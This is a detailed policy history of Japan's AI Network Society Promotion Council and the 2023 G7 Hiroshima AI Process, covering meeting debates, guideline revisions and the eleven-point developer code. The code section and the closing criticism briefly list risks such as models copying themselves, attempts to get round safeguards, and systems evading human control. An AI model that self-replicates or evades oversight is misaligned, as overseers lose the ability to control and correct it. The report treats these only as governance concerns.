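# Japan's AI Network Society Promotion Council and generative AI in 2023

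## The Promotion Council and the situation it faced in spring 2023

The AI Network Society Promotion Council (AIネットワーク社会推進会議, the "Promotion Council") is an expert panel of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), whose responsibilities include telecommunications. It studies the social, economic, ethical and legal questions that AI raises, and has drafted several of the country's AI guidelines since it started in October 2016. In 2023 it turned to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Japan held the 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The Promotion Council debated generative AI on 28 June, heard from MIC officials about the G7 talks that became the Hiroshima AI Process, and reviewed a draft of new guidelines for business in December.

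The panel has two English names. The official one is "Conference toward AI Network Society", which MIC uses in *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2022), a press release on that year's report. "AI Network Society Promotion Council" is a closer translation of the Japanese.

### Members and powers

Under the Promotion Council's terms of reference, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）* (2018), the head of the ministry's Institute for Information and Communications Policy convenes the council and names its chair and vice-chair. The institute's research department acts as secretariat. The chair calls the meetings, may invite outsiders to speak and may set up sub-groups. Meetings and papers are public unless the chair decides otherwise.

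The same document gives the Council three main tasks: to develop guidance on the use of AI, to follow up international discussion of its earlier draft for developers, and to propose policies for bringing AI into use. These tasks are limited to study and advice, and the terms give the Council no power to bind companies or the ministry. Its guidelines are soft law, which the government expects organisations to follow even though, unlike hard law, it is not legally binding.

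The Council had 43 members in October 2018, not counting four senior academic advisers. Most were scholars of law, economics, computer science and other fields. Other members included executives from NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NTT Data, a large bank and the Japanese arms of IBM, Google and Microsoft. A few members represented consumers, from the housewives' federation Shufuren, a telecommunications consumers' network and a group concerned with older people and technology. The Promotion Council's member list of December 2024 has much the same mix. Some of the firms most affected by AI guidelines therefore helped draft them, which probably made the guidelines more workable and may also have kept them mild. Officials of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was to write its own AI guidelines, attended as observers.

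Osamu Sudo, a specialist in information studies, chaired the Council in 2018, when he was at the University of Tokyo, and in 2023, when he was at Chuo University. Hitoshi Mitomo of Waseda University was vice-chair in 2018. By June 2022 the vice-chair was Susumu Hirano, dean of the Chuo faculty where Sudo also taught. Sudo and Hirano still held their positions in August 2026, according to the Council's member list, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2026).

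Hirano also chairs the AI Governance Review Group (AIガバナンス検討会), the sub-group that works on the guidelines and follows the international debate. A slide deck by the secretariat, *ＡＩ経済検討会及びデータ専門分科会 成果と課題* (2022), shows the Review Group beside a second sub-group, on the economics of AI. In 2022 and 2023 the Review Group met jointly with the full Council, so each joint meeting has two numbers in the minutes. For example, the Council's 24th meeting was also the Review Group's 20th.

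### Three texts from two ministries

Work on the guidelines began shortly before the Council was formed. Between February and June 2016, a predecessor panel at the same institute drew up eight draft principles for AI development. The MIC minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented them to the G7's information and communications ministers at their meeting in Takamatsu, in western Japan, on 29 and 30 April. She proposed that governments continue the discussion in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and elsewhere, and the other countries agreed. MIC then reorganised the panel into the Promotion Council, partly to write the fuller draft that such talks would need.

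That draft came out in July 2017 as the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". It covered what AI developers should do, but it was first used in diplomacy, and five years later its title still included the word "draft". The Council next turned to the use of AI, publishing draft principles for users and data providers in July 2018 and, building on them, the "AI Utilization Guidelines" in August 2019. These were for companies that provide AI services to others and for organisations that use AI in their business. Soichiro Kozuka, a law professor on the Council, recalled in the minutes of its 24th meeting (2023) that the members had discussed whom to cover and had decided to leave out end users. By 2023, end users included pupils who used ChatGPT for their homework.

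In its annual report for 2022, *報告書２０２２*, the Council described the Takamatsu meeting as the trigger for the international debate that led to the OECD's recommendation on AI in May 2019 and the G20's AI principles a month later. The Council has an interest in presenting events this way. The order of events is consistent with its account but does not show how much of the OECD text came from Japan.

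METI had published its own "Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles" in July 2021, followed by version 1.1 on 28 January 2022. The guidelines were for businesses that develop and operate AI systems. They set out actions that a company should take, gave invented examples of companies taking them, and showed how a company could measure the gap between its practice and its own governance goals. At the June 2023 meeting, Review Group member Ochiai said that METI's text explained how a firm could check itself, while the Council's texts covered risks and responses broadly without going far into practice.

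Japan thus had three overlapping sets of guidelines. MIC's panel had written one for developers and then one for users, and METI had followed with a third that addressed company management. A company that trained a model, sold a service based on it and used the service in its own offices would have had reason to consult all three, as well as the "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI", seven general principles that the government had adopted for the whole country.

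The Council was already reconsidering its two texts before ChatGPT appeared. It explained in its 2022 report that the texts were some years old, that governments and other bodies in Japan and abroad had issued many newer guidelines, and that some of the good practice companies described went beyond what the texts covered. Members had also held three hearings on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law. The report's review ends with a list of points for revision, but the Council based that list on experience with an earlier generation of systems.

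### From ChatGPT to the Hiroshima summit

ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of party leaders in Tokyo. At the end of March 2023, a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) finished a draft white paper. *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) opens by declaring that a new era of artificial intelligence has begun. One expert had told the team that AI would probably affect nearly all existing white-collar work. The team also saw an economic opportunity in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that services such as ChatGPT run on, and called for a new national strategy.

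The first international step came at the end of April, when the G7's digital and technology ministers met at Takasaki, in Gunma prefecture. Two Japanese ministers summarised the outcome in written statements attached to the AI Strategy Council's minutes of 11 May 2023. According to the MIC minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, the ministers agreed on an action plan to promote interoperability between national approaches to AI governance, meaning that a company that meets one country's rules should already meet much of what another requires. They also agreed to quickly assess the opportunities and problems of generative AI and to create a G7 forum to discuss them. The METI minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, highlighted five principles for governing new technologies, including generative AI: making use of opportunities for innovation, the rule of law, due process, democracy and respect for human rights.

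On 9 May Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced a new expert body for the whole government, the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議). Jiji Press, in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023), reported that Kishida had in mind both AI's potential and its risks, such as breaches of privacy and copyright and the spread of false information. The AI Strategy Council was separate from the Promotion Council, though the two shared people. Its chair, the University of Tokyo AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, was a member of the Promotion Council, and Arisa Ema, one of its eight members, belonged to the AI Governance Review Group. But the AI Strategy Council met at the prime minister's office with ministers present, and it could address every ministry at once.

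The first meeting, on 11 May, lasted forty minutes. Several members, whom the minutes do not name, spoke about regulation. One thought that a plain choice for or against hard law was becoming unproductive. This member thought well-designed regulation of serious risks to human rights, security or democracy could make business more predictable, but detailed rules would be hard to keep up to date with the technology. Another wanted soft law as far as possible, with new measures only where existing law fell short. A third, reporting on a World Economic Forum meeting about generative AI two weeks earlier, said that some people there favoured something like the approval process for medicines, with proof of safety before release. Prime Minister Kishida said that other countries were also looking for a balance between promotion and regulation, and that Japan, as chair of the G7, had to lead in making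 common rules. He then asked a team of officials from across the ministries to start work at once.

The G7 leaders met at Hiroshima later in May. They confirmed the need for AI governance in line with the group's shared values and instructed the responsible ministers to discuss generative AI promptly in the forum agreed at Takasaki, now named the "Hiroshima AI Process", and to report the results before the end of the year. At the AI Strategy Council's second meeting, on 26 May 2023, Matsumoto announced that the G7 working group would hold its first session on 30 May.

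### The interim discussion points of 26 May

At that second meeting, fifteen days after the first, the AI Strategy Council also settled its first substantial paper, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023). An official English summary exists as the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*; "interim discussion points" is closer to the Japanese. The members listed seven areas of concern:

1. Leaks of confidential information and improper use of personal data. A provider could, for instance, infer a user's interests from conversations and use them for advertising.
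2. Crime that is easier to commit and harder to recognise, such as fraud with cheap but convincing voices and images, or access to instructions for making weapons and drugs.
3. Disinformation that destabilises society. A fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon had just moved share prices in the United States.
4. More sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on AI systems themselves.
5. The handling of generative AI in schools, where it could undermine homework and pupils' creativity but could also adapt teaching to each child.
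6. Copyright infringement, with the prospect of more disputes than individual rights holders could manage.
7. Unemployment, which might now reach writers, illustrators and members of the professions as well as people in routine inspection and screening jobs.

On crime and disinformation, the members pointed to criminal law provisions that already applied, and recommended looking at foreign practice if these proved insufficient. Loss of human control over AI is not among the seven concerns, although an annex on debates abroad mentions the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The members also warned that if Japan used too little AI, it could fall behind in productivity, lose access to foreign services and see its digital trade deficit, which they put at 4 trillion yen, grow further.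 Although the list was interim, an MIC official, Ogura (2023), in *生成ＡＩ時代の安全なＡＩ利活用環境整備について*, still presented all seven concerns to a cloud industry conference in September.

On regulation, the AI Strategy Council took up the argument of 11 May and warned against treating hard and soft law as an either-or choice. It said developers and providers should first comply with existing laws and guidelines, and the government should consider further measures where these were not enough. Because this approach relied on existing guidelines, the members called on the government to consider the revisions that the spread of generative AI required, in coordination with work abroad and with third-party certification and audits in mind. A footnote lists MIC's 2019 guidelines and METI's 2022 guidelines, followed by "etc.", but does not mention the 2017 draft for developers. The members did not ask for the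 guidelines to be merged, so the single text that officials outlined to the Promotion Council in June went further than their request.

One member explained at the meeting that the older guidelines stressed fairness, privacy and human oversight because they were written for AI that recognises and predicts. With conversational systems, the member said, personal dignity, the manipulation of feelings and people's dependence on machines mattered much more. Another member was less sure that so much had changed and saw many of the problems as extensions of old ones. Matsumoto accepted that the guidelines had to be updated. The minister said they should suit the wide range of uses of generative AI and tell developers, providers and users clearly what each needed to know. The revision would also take account of progress in the Hiroshima AI Process, in which negotiations had not yet begun.

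The Promotion Council as a whole played little part in these events. It held its 22nd meeting on 22 June 2022 and its 24th on 28 June 2023. The date of the 23rd is uncertain, so the full Council may have met once between ChatGPT's release and the June 2023 meeting, or not at all. If it did meet, it probably did so before the end of April, since officials began the June meeting by reporting on Takasaki and Hiroshima. The sub-group on the economics of AI exchanged e-mails from 7 to 14 December 2022, just after the release, to approve its own annual report, but its minutes (2022) record no other business.

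## The meeting of 28 June 2023: what members said about generative AI

The Promotion Council held its 24th meeting jointly with the AI Governance Review Group on 28 June 2023. The meeting was online and lasted ninety minutes. According to MIC's member lists for that day, the Council had forty members. Twenty-six of them attended, one through a deputy, along with ten people who belonged only to the Review Group. At least fourteen MIC officials also attended, including two vice-ministers.

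The Council's minutes summarize the main exchanges. They include remarks by eight members besides the two chairs, Sudo and Hirano. They include none from the three consumer representatives, who attended, or from Yutaka Matsuo and Arisa Ema, who had helped write the AI Strategy Council's interim discussion points a month earlier.

### Agenda and working method

Yoichi Iida, MIC's special negotiator for international communications strategy, first presented the results of the G7 meetings at Takasaki and Hiroshima. The secretariat then described the AI Strategy Council and its interim discussion points, and presented a plan to revise the existing guidelines. For reference, members received the OECD's recommendation on AI, the draft of a Council of Europe treaty and three competing versions of the European Union's AI Act.

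Two papers on the revision went only to members. One explained how officials meant to draw up the new guidelines, and the other was a "skeleton", or outline. Readers of the minutes can therefore see the members' comments but not the outline they were commenting on. A draft skeleton was among the papers for the AI Strategy Council's fifth meeting on 8 September, but that was after ten more weeks of work.

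The secretariat also proposed to continue the revision by mailing list, so that the Council would in effect be permanently in session. Nobody objected to working this way, but Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a professor of policy studies at Chuo University, asked for a different tool if the budget allowed, and the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai suggested Slack or Teams. Sudo replied in closing that time was very short and that they had to start at once. He invited members to send questions or opinions to the secretariat or the whole list at any time. The arrangement suited a text due by the end of the year, but it makes the members' influence hard to trace because there are no public minutes of e-mails.

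### Whether generative AI was too narrow a subject

Hiroshi Nakagawa, who led a team at the AI research centre of the national institute RIKEN, thought the whole discussion focused too much on ChatGPT, which he saw as only one example. Companies would treat a general-purpose language model as infrastructure and build on it by fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), by prompt engineering (careful wording of the instructions to the model) or by attaching other components. A company might use such a system only in-house. Conflicts would begin when the results left the company and affected other firms or individuals, and would involve contracts, copyright and other law. Nakagawa said the interim discussion points contained little about this, and that guidelines that ignored it would be of no practical use.

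The criticism was largely fair. The interim discussion points recommended sorting risks and responses by developer, service provider and user. But most of the seven concerns listed were harms that a finished service can cause, such as leaks or fake images. There was little on how a company that adapts another company's model should divide responsibility with the model's maker.

Ochiai agreed that the guidelines should assign duties to types of organisation, but pointed out that one organisation may perform several functions. He suggested adding notes to direct such organisations to every part that applied to them, and said the drafters should leave room to discuss duties function by function. He also wanted the category of data providers to cover suppliers of data for conventional AI as well as generative AI.

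Hiroshi Yamakawa objected to the narrow focus for a different reason. He headed the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes research on brain-inspired general AI. He said people were already making ChatGPT act autonomously through Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model split a goal into steps and carry them out with little human input. The Council had discussed autonomy in earlier years, he said, and would have to return to it. Yamakawa also wanted some attention given to the risk that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like ability across most tasks. Having found nothing on this in the meeting's papers, he asked whether anyone knew of international discussions about how to respond if AGI were built outside a country's jurisdiction, but the minutes contain no answer.

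Iida responded to the general complaint about scope by saying that MIC understood generative AI was only one kind of AI, but the leaders had given the ministers "homework", starting with a common G7 position on generative AI. MIC's summary of the summit declaration supports this, listing suggested topics such as governance, intellectual property, transparency and disinformation. Iida expected negotiators to face the question of how generative AI differed from older systems, which the G7 would not have time to settle. He thought the wider discussion would probably return to the OECD.

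Takamura, an MIC counsellor who spoke for the officials on the guidelines, replied to Yamakawa that he wanted to establish what to do now, and feared that thinking too far ahead would leave everyone unsure how to act. He described the plan as a rush job to produce something publishable. He said people would probably call the version finished by the end of the year inadequate and want to keep discussing it, but the first goal was to have it.

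Both officials replied about time and mandate, and neither argued that the members were wrong about the technology. Others in government circles shared the members' doubts about the focus. In May, Okada, a lawyer on the AI Strategy Council, had urged the government in a paper for the council's second meeting to separate problems specific to AI, or to generative AI, from those that existing rules could handle. The interim discussion points themselves contain a reminder that conventional AI would remain the better tool for some jobs.

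Takamura, giving what he called a personal view, told Nakagawa that the guidelines should set out what those who make, provide and use AI owe to society and to individuals, and what they therefore have to do. He thought the main benefit of merging MIC's texts with METI's was that the new guidelines could also explain how an organisation should assess its systems and run them in practice.

The members who wanted a wider scope largely got it. *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）の概要*, an official overview of the guidelines published in April 2024, describes them as covering all AI systems and services, including general ones. Autonomy took longer to become a mainstream topic, but by July 2026 a Cabinet Office briefing had a separate chapter on AI agents, which were expected to help relieve Japan's labour shortage.

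Yamakawa also said that Europe and the United States strongly emphasised human-centredness, whereas Japan's values and cultural background favoured people and AI living together. He said Japan should present this abroad as a vision of the future. No official at the meeting took up the idea. The AI Strategy Council's members had written something similar in May, when they named the cartoon robots Doraemon and Astro Boy as part of an intangible national asset. The idea is hard to reconcile with Japan's policy, because the government's 2019 principles have "human-centric" in their title.

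### A domestic text with a use in diplomacy

Jitsuzumi asked whether Japan meant to offer the new guidelines to the G7 as a proposal for one common text or was writing rules of its own. Takamura answered that they were Japanese rules but would help in the negotiations. He expected the most important G7 agreement to concern general principles, which negotiators would find hard to discuss without some idea of how a country might apply them. The guidelines would show them how Japan would do so.

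He then described three levels of rules:

1. The G7 agreement that would come out of the Hiroshima AI Process.
2. A revision of the OECD's AI principles, which he described as an agreement among the advanced capitalist countries.
3. The Japanese guidelines, as one country's way of putting the agreements above them into practice.

He said the guidelines would be in harmony with the two international levels but could well differ somewhat from American or European rules. This modest idea of interoperability requires countries to start from the same principles, but leaves open whether a European regulator would accept anything a company has done to satisfy Japan's guidelines.

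The scheme's timing was also a problem. In June 2023 the G7 countries had only begun to negotiate and the OECD had not yet revised its principles, but MIC wanted its own text ready by December, so the drafters had to fit the guidelines to agreements that did not yet exist. Overlapping personnel made this easier. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) identifies Yoichi Iida as chair of both the G7 working group on the Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy. Members elected him to the OECD post in November 2019, according to *Yoichi Iida*, a conference profile from Informa Connect.

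In the same answer, Takamura cited the interim discussion points and said that the government had not ruled out hard law in the form of compulsory standards. He presented the guidelines as what officials could finish in 2023, with legislation still possible later. This clarified the government's position, since voluntary guidelines can look like a decision against regulation. He did not name any gap that a law might fill.

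Jitsuzumi remained concerned about Japan's influence. Drawing on his experience of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body of governments and experts, he warned that Japan's opinion counted as one vote. In the G7, he said, France, Germany and Italy moved together and, with the EU's representatives, amounted to four. The G7 works by consensus rather than formal votes, so he was describing bargaining weight. He said that if Japan wanted the G7 principles to reflect its approach, it should seek the other countries' understanding before the end of the year, or arrange for Japanese experts to meet foreign ones while the discussion was still going on.

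Sudo agreed that Japan should make good use of international bodies and that the drafters should keep this in mind, but the minutes record no promise to hold the expert meetings that Jitsuzumi had proposed. Sudo had been on expert groups of both the OECD and GPAI, as his Tokyo Foundation profile shows.

### Endo's common yardstick

Nobuhiro Endo, a senior adviser to the electronics company NEC and a vice-chair of the business federation Keidanren, supported a single set of guidelines because it would help companies developing AI in Japan. He said interoperability required a common yardstick and asked whether the revision would deal with one. If two countries both require AI to be "safe" but test for safety differently, a manufacturer may still have to test its product twice. Endo also asked how Japan would explain its approach to the Global South and to groups such as Asia-Pacific Economic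 Cooperation (APEC).

Takamura answered with the example of the EU, whose institutions had produced three versions of the AI Act. He considered the version from the Council, which represents the member states, the friendliest to innovation. Even that version required officially recognized bodies to certify high-risk AI. It also provided for the registration of conformity certificates and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements. The EU would presumably put this system into operation once its institutions agreed on a final law. Given the EU's plans, Takamura doubted that Japan's guidelines could go very far into technical detail. He accepted that somebody had to write down the common yardstick, but he saw whether it belonged in the general text by MIC and METI as a separate question.

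Iida said that an agreement among the G7 alone would not be very effective, so Japan meant to extend it through the OECD and GPAI, cooperation with south-east Asian countries and outreach to the Global South. The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum that autumn would be one opportunity to do this. Japan would start with countries that shared democratic values. MIC followed this course over the next two years, and by November 2025 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of supporting countries, had 59 members, according to a secretariat report to the Review Group.

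Endo did not accept the answer about the yardstick. He repeated that systems could not be interoperable without one, and asked officials to state explicitly that it was necessary and that countries would try to create it together. He had some support from the G7 ministers' action plan from April, which, according to a Cabinet Office (内閣府) summary, backed international technical standards and wide participation in writing them. Sudo recalled that at an OECD meeting he and Iida had attended, a speaker in a Google presentation had argued for using third parties such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and many participants had praised the suggestion. Sudo wanted Japan to speak up at such meetings and told Endo that NEC had an important part to play.

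This would move the detailed work on measurement to standards bodies, where engineers from large companies do much of the drafting. That division of labour is reasonable for a ministry with six months to produce a text, but it would have done little to help a Japanese company that wanted to know in 2023 how to show that its system was fair or safe.

### Copyright and enforcement

Japan's copyright law was already unusually open to the training of AI. Under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, as amended in 2018, anyone may use a protected work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" for data analysis, or for another purpose that does not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. This English wording comes from the Japan Patent Attorneys Association's paper *Copyright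 infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works* (2025). Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) adds that the exception covers commercial use and, unlike the EU's, does not let owners opt out.

Kozuka, the law professor who had worked on the 2019 guidelines, worried that disputes over copyright and the use of people's likenesses would drive the training of models out of Japan, which he thought would be counterproductive. Copyright lets owners forbid the use of their work, and he wondered whether the law could instead give them a claim to payment, so that training could go ahead.

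Takamura said that the government's intellectual property headquarters was separately handling such matters, including whether the exception should be unconditional and what counted as serious harm to an owner. He doubted that Kozuka's suggestion would get far, because a use for which owners could demand payment would no longer be a limitation on copyright. His reasoning is legally debatable, because Article 35 of the same Act lets schools send works to pupils online without permission, while the school's operator pays compensation. Takamura may have meant only that letting owners claim payment would remove the advantage that Article 30-4 gives developers, who now owe nothing.

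The question soon went to copyright specialists. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, an expert council began discussing in July 2023 how the current Copyright Act applied to AI, so that people would not have to wait for court decisions to accumulate. Ueno writes in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that the resulting "General Understanding" of 15 March 2024 addresses whether training infringes copyright, whether AI output infringes it and whether that output can be protected by copyright. Kozuka's claim to payment was outside the experts' task because it would have required new legislation, and they were interpreting existing law.

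Shuya Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University, asked what rights would be worth if nobody could enforce them. Intellectual property rights, especially patents, are essentially territorial, so a Japanese patent has effect in Japan. He doubted that this notion of jurisdiction always made sense for AI that operates across networks. He wanted governments to clarify jurisdiction over AI, apply the territorial principle more flexibly and cooperate more closely. He also thought that any guidelines needed to consider legal remedies to be effective. Takamura referred this to the intellectual property headquarters too. The minutes contain no separate reply on jurisdiction, which voluntary Japanese guidelines could not have changed anyway.

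Norishige Morimoto, the chief technology officer of IBM Japan, said that Japan was far more at risk of making AI unusable through excessive rules than of losing information, because most of the data in AI systems came from abroad. He thought that people discussing intellectual property tended to imagine their own rights being taken. He agreed with the focus on risk and wanted a fuller discussion of data, governance and the whole development process, as well as the algorithms.

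The minutes record no figures from him, and he worked for a company that sold AI. He also weighed gains and losses for the country as a whole, but the fact that most of the other training data is foreign does not help a Japanese illustrator whose work a model imitates.

### End users

Takamura agreed with Morimoto. If Japan imposed restrictions, he said, unrestricted services would appear abroad and people would use them anyway, much as employees use software that their company has not approved. He thought rules would lose their effect unless they also bound end users and consumers, whom the 2019 guidelines had left out. He mentioned this as a difficulty to bear in mind and did not propose binding them.

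Kozuka had already said that the debate had entered a new phase, because end users were now prominent in questions such as how schools should use ChatGPT. The AI Strategy Council's members had partly recognised this in May. Their category of AI users included individuals as well as companies, and they wanted the government to tell users about the risks and improve their understanding of AI. The education ministry was preparing its own guidance for schools and aimed to issue it before the summer.

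The new guidelines kept the older limit on who is covered. According to the official overview of version 1.0, they apply to everyone involved with AI in the course of business, including public bodies, but not to people who use it for other purposes.

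## The Hiroshima AI Process principles and code of conduct

Between June and December 2023, the G7 governments negotiated two voluntary documents on "advanced AI systems", their term for the most capable AI, including foundation models and generative AI. The Guiding Principles set out what organisations should do, and the Code of Conduct explains in more detail how developers should do it.

### From a questionnaire to a framework

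The G7 leaders had asked at Hiroshima for an early review of the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire and published the results on 7 September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The answers reflect the governments' views in the first half of the year. The governments ranked disinformation first among the risks, followed by copyright and privacy, then bias and discrimination, according to a speaker at a Canadian parliamentary committee whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca. The main opportunities they identified included higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

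The G7 has seven member countries, and the EU also takes part, so one or two different answers could have changed the order. The ranking is a useful guide to what the negotiators cared about, but it does not measure how likely or serious each harm was.

On the day the report came out, MIC hosted a one-hour online meeting of the G7's digital and technology ministers (*Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, 2023). In their September statement (2023), the ministers promised principles and a code of conduct for developers, to be followed by principles for everyone involved with AI. They also listed ten draft principles for developers.

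The final version has eleven principles. The negotiators extended some of the duties in the first ten and qualified others. The draft's safety measures applied before a system's release, while those in the final text cover its whole life, and the principle on sharing information now includes reports of incidents. The duty to develop watermarks or similar techniques now applies only "where technically feasible", and the call to align with recognised technical standards became a call to adopt them "where appropriate". The eleventh principle, on data and intellectual property, was new, although the ministers had announced in September that they would keep working on both subjects.

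The leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles for developers and the Code of Conduct on 30 October. In the G7 leaders' statement (2023), they called on developers to commit to the Code, and told their ministers to complete a wider framework by the end of the year and to consult people inside and outside the G7. The ministers met online again on 1 December and endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. As the G7 ministers' December statement (2023) sets out, it has four parts:

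1. The OECD's report on generative AI.
2. The Guiding Principles, now in one version for developers and another for all AI actors.
3. The Code of Conduct.
4. Joint projects with the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and others, including a competition for ideas to counter disinformation.

The PDF version of the G7 statement (2023) adds that the projects should help evaluate technology for identifying where content came from and technology for labelling it as AI-generated.

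The ministers called the package the first successful international framework of its kind. It was too early to call it successful, since they were still planning how to monitor whether developers followed the Code. They also accepted that policies would differ between G7 members, which fits the three levels of rules that Takamura had described to the Promotion Council in June.

### The eleven actions

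The G7's eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is meant for any organisation that develops the most advanced systems, including universities and public bodies. Under the code, an organisation's effort should be in proportion to the risk.

Action 1 covers testing and the reduction of risks. Developers should test a system at several points in its life, especially before release, and should use independent outsiders as well as their own staff. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave. Developers should also be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system. They commit to paying attention to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

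- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- dangers to health and safety, for instance from a system that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law;
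- threats to democratic values and human rights, including through disinformation;
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

The AI Strategy Council's interim discussion points of May covered weapons, cyber attacks and disinformation, but not models that copy themselves. Self-copying is closer to the issue of autonomy, which Hiroshi Yamakawa raised at the June meeting. The Code contains no test for any of the seven risks and no level of danger at which a developer should hold back a release. A general clause rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but does not define "substantial".

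Under action 2, developers should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with what they find. The G7 encourages them to invite outsiders to report problems, for example by offering prizes, and to keep records of reported incidents.

Action 3 says developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering its safety evaluations, capabilities and limits, effects on society and red-teaming results. Action 4 says they should also tell one another, governments and researchers about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They may protect their intellectual property and need to inform public authorities only "as appropriate", so a company could claim to follow action 4 while withholding much of what a regulator would want to know.

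Actions 5 and 6 cover governance and security. Developers should adopt and publish policies for managing risk, update them regularly and train their staff to follow them. They should also protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who obtains a copy may be able to run the model without the developer's controls. The recommended protections include limited access, secure storage and a programme to detect insider threats.

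Action 7 covers content provenance, meaning information on where a text, image or recording came from. Where technically feasible, developers should use watermarks or other techniques that identify the service or model that produced the content, but the information need not identify the user. Developers should also try to offer tools that let people check whether content came from their system.

Under Actions 8 to 10, developers should fund research on safety and social risks, prioritize AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education, and contribute to international technical standards. Action 10 comes closest to the common yardstick that Nobuhiro Endo had asked for in June. It encourages companies to help write standards, including for testing, but does not name a technical standard they should meet.

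Under action 11, the G7 encourages developers to manage data quality to reduce harmful bias, and to introduce safeguards for privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. Developers should also obey applicable laws. The action does not harmonise those laws, so a developer training a model in Japan could still rely on the country's broad copyright exception for data analysis.

### The twelfth principle

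The Guiding Principles and the Code have almost identical headings for their eleven points and differ mainly in detail and audience. In the version of the Guiding Principles for all AI actors, each of the eleven principles is a single sentence. The one on security calls for robust controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats. Under the same heading, the Code adds several paragraphs of recommendations, such as limiting access to model weights and regularly reviewing security measures. The G7 wrote the Code only for developers of advanced systems and wants them to commit to it. From December the Guiding Principles were for all AI actors, so a company that offers or uses another company's system should also follow those that apply to its role. The ministers recognised that some points can apply only to developers.

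The G7 also added a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use. Under this principle, AI actors should improve their own understanding of AI and, where appropriate, other people's, including of how advanced systems can worsen risks such as disinformation. The G7 encourages them to share information about new risks and weaknesses.

This principle applies to users, whom MIC's 2019 guidelines had covered only if they used AI in business. It is also the easiest of the twelve to satisfy, since a short training course would probably be enough. The framework also makes clear that the relevant principles apply to users of open-source models. This matters because a user who downloads such a model may be able to change it or remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge.

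### What connected the G7 texts to the Promotion Council

Iida, who chaired the G7 working group, briefed the Council on 28 June, 30 October and 20 December 2023. At the October and December meetings, he spoke before the secretariat presented the draft AI Guidelines for Business.

The second briefing took place online on the day of the leaders' statement, from 13:30 to 15:00, according to the minutes of the Council's 25th meeting (2023). The minutes list twenty members of the Council and seven others from the Review Group, including deputies, as attending. Endo and Yamakawa were not among them. A single sentence reports that Iida gave an overview of the Hiroshima AI Process, the secretariat described progress on the guidelines, and members then held a discussion. The minutes of the 26th meeting (2023), on 20 December, are just as brief. Unlike the June minutes, neither document records who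 spoke in the discussion or what they said.

Neither these minutes nor the G7 statements contain evidence that a Council member's opinion changed the G7 text. Seven governments and the EU had to agree on the documents of 30 October, so the wording was probably fixed before the Council met that afternoon. Comments at that meeting could still have influenced the principles for all AI actors, which the ministers endorsed a month later. The whole framework was complete by the December meeting.

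That leaves the June meeting and the mailing list the Council used between meetings. Two subjects from the June meeting, technical standards and intellectual property, appear in the final principles. But the G7 ministers had already supported international standards in April, and the leaders had listed intellectual property as a topic in May, so both would probably have been included anyway. In December the ministers acknowledged the OECD's report as an input and thanked "numerous stakeholders around the globe" without naming them. Members may have influenced Iida in conversation or by e-mail, but his negotiating position is not public. The influence that can be documented went the other way, from the G7 texts to the guidelines the Council was reviewing.

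### Objections to a voluntary code

The main criticisms of the Code are that it is voluntary and that much of it is too vague to check. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group that belongs to the process's own community of partners, made the first criticism in a statement to the G7 in June 2025. It argued that voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, a point reproduced on its page *Hiroshima AI Process*. CAIDP wanted the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law that would ban some uses and require the shutdown of systems that evade human control. The *AI for Good* report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, makes the same criticism more mildly, describing the Code as flexible but heavily dependent on the willingness of companies and governments.

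The wording supports the complaint about vagueness. Under action 6, for example, a developer should keep model weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Two companies could protect their weights to very different standards and both claim to have followed the Code.

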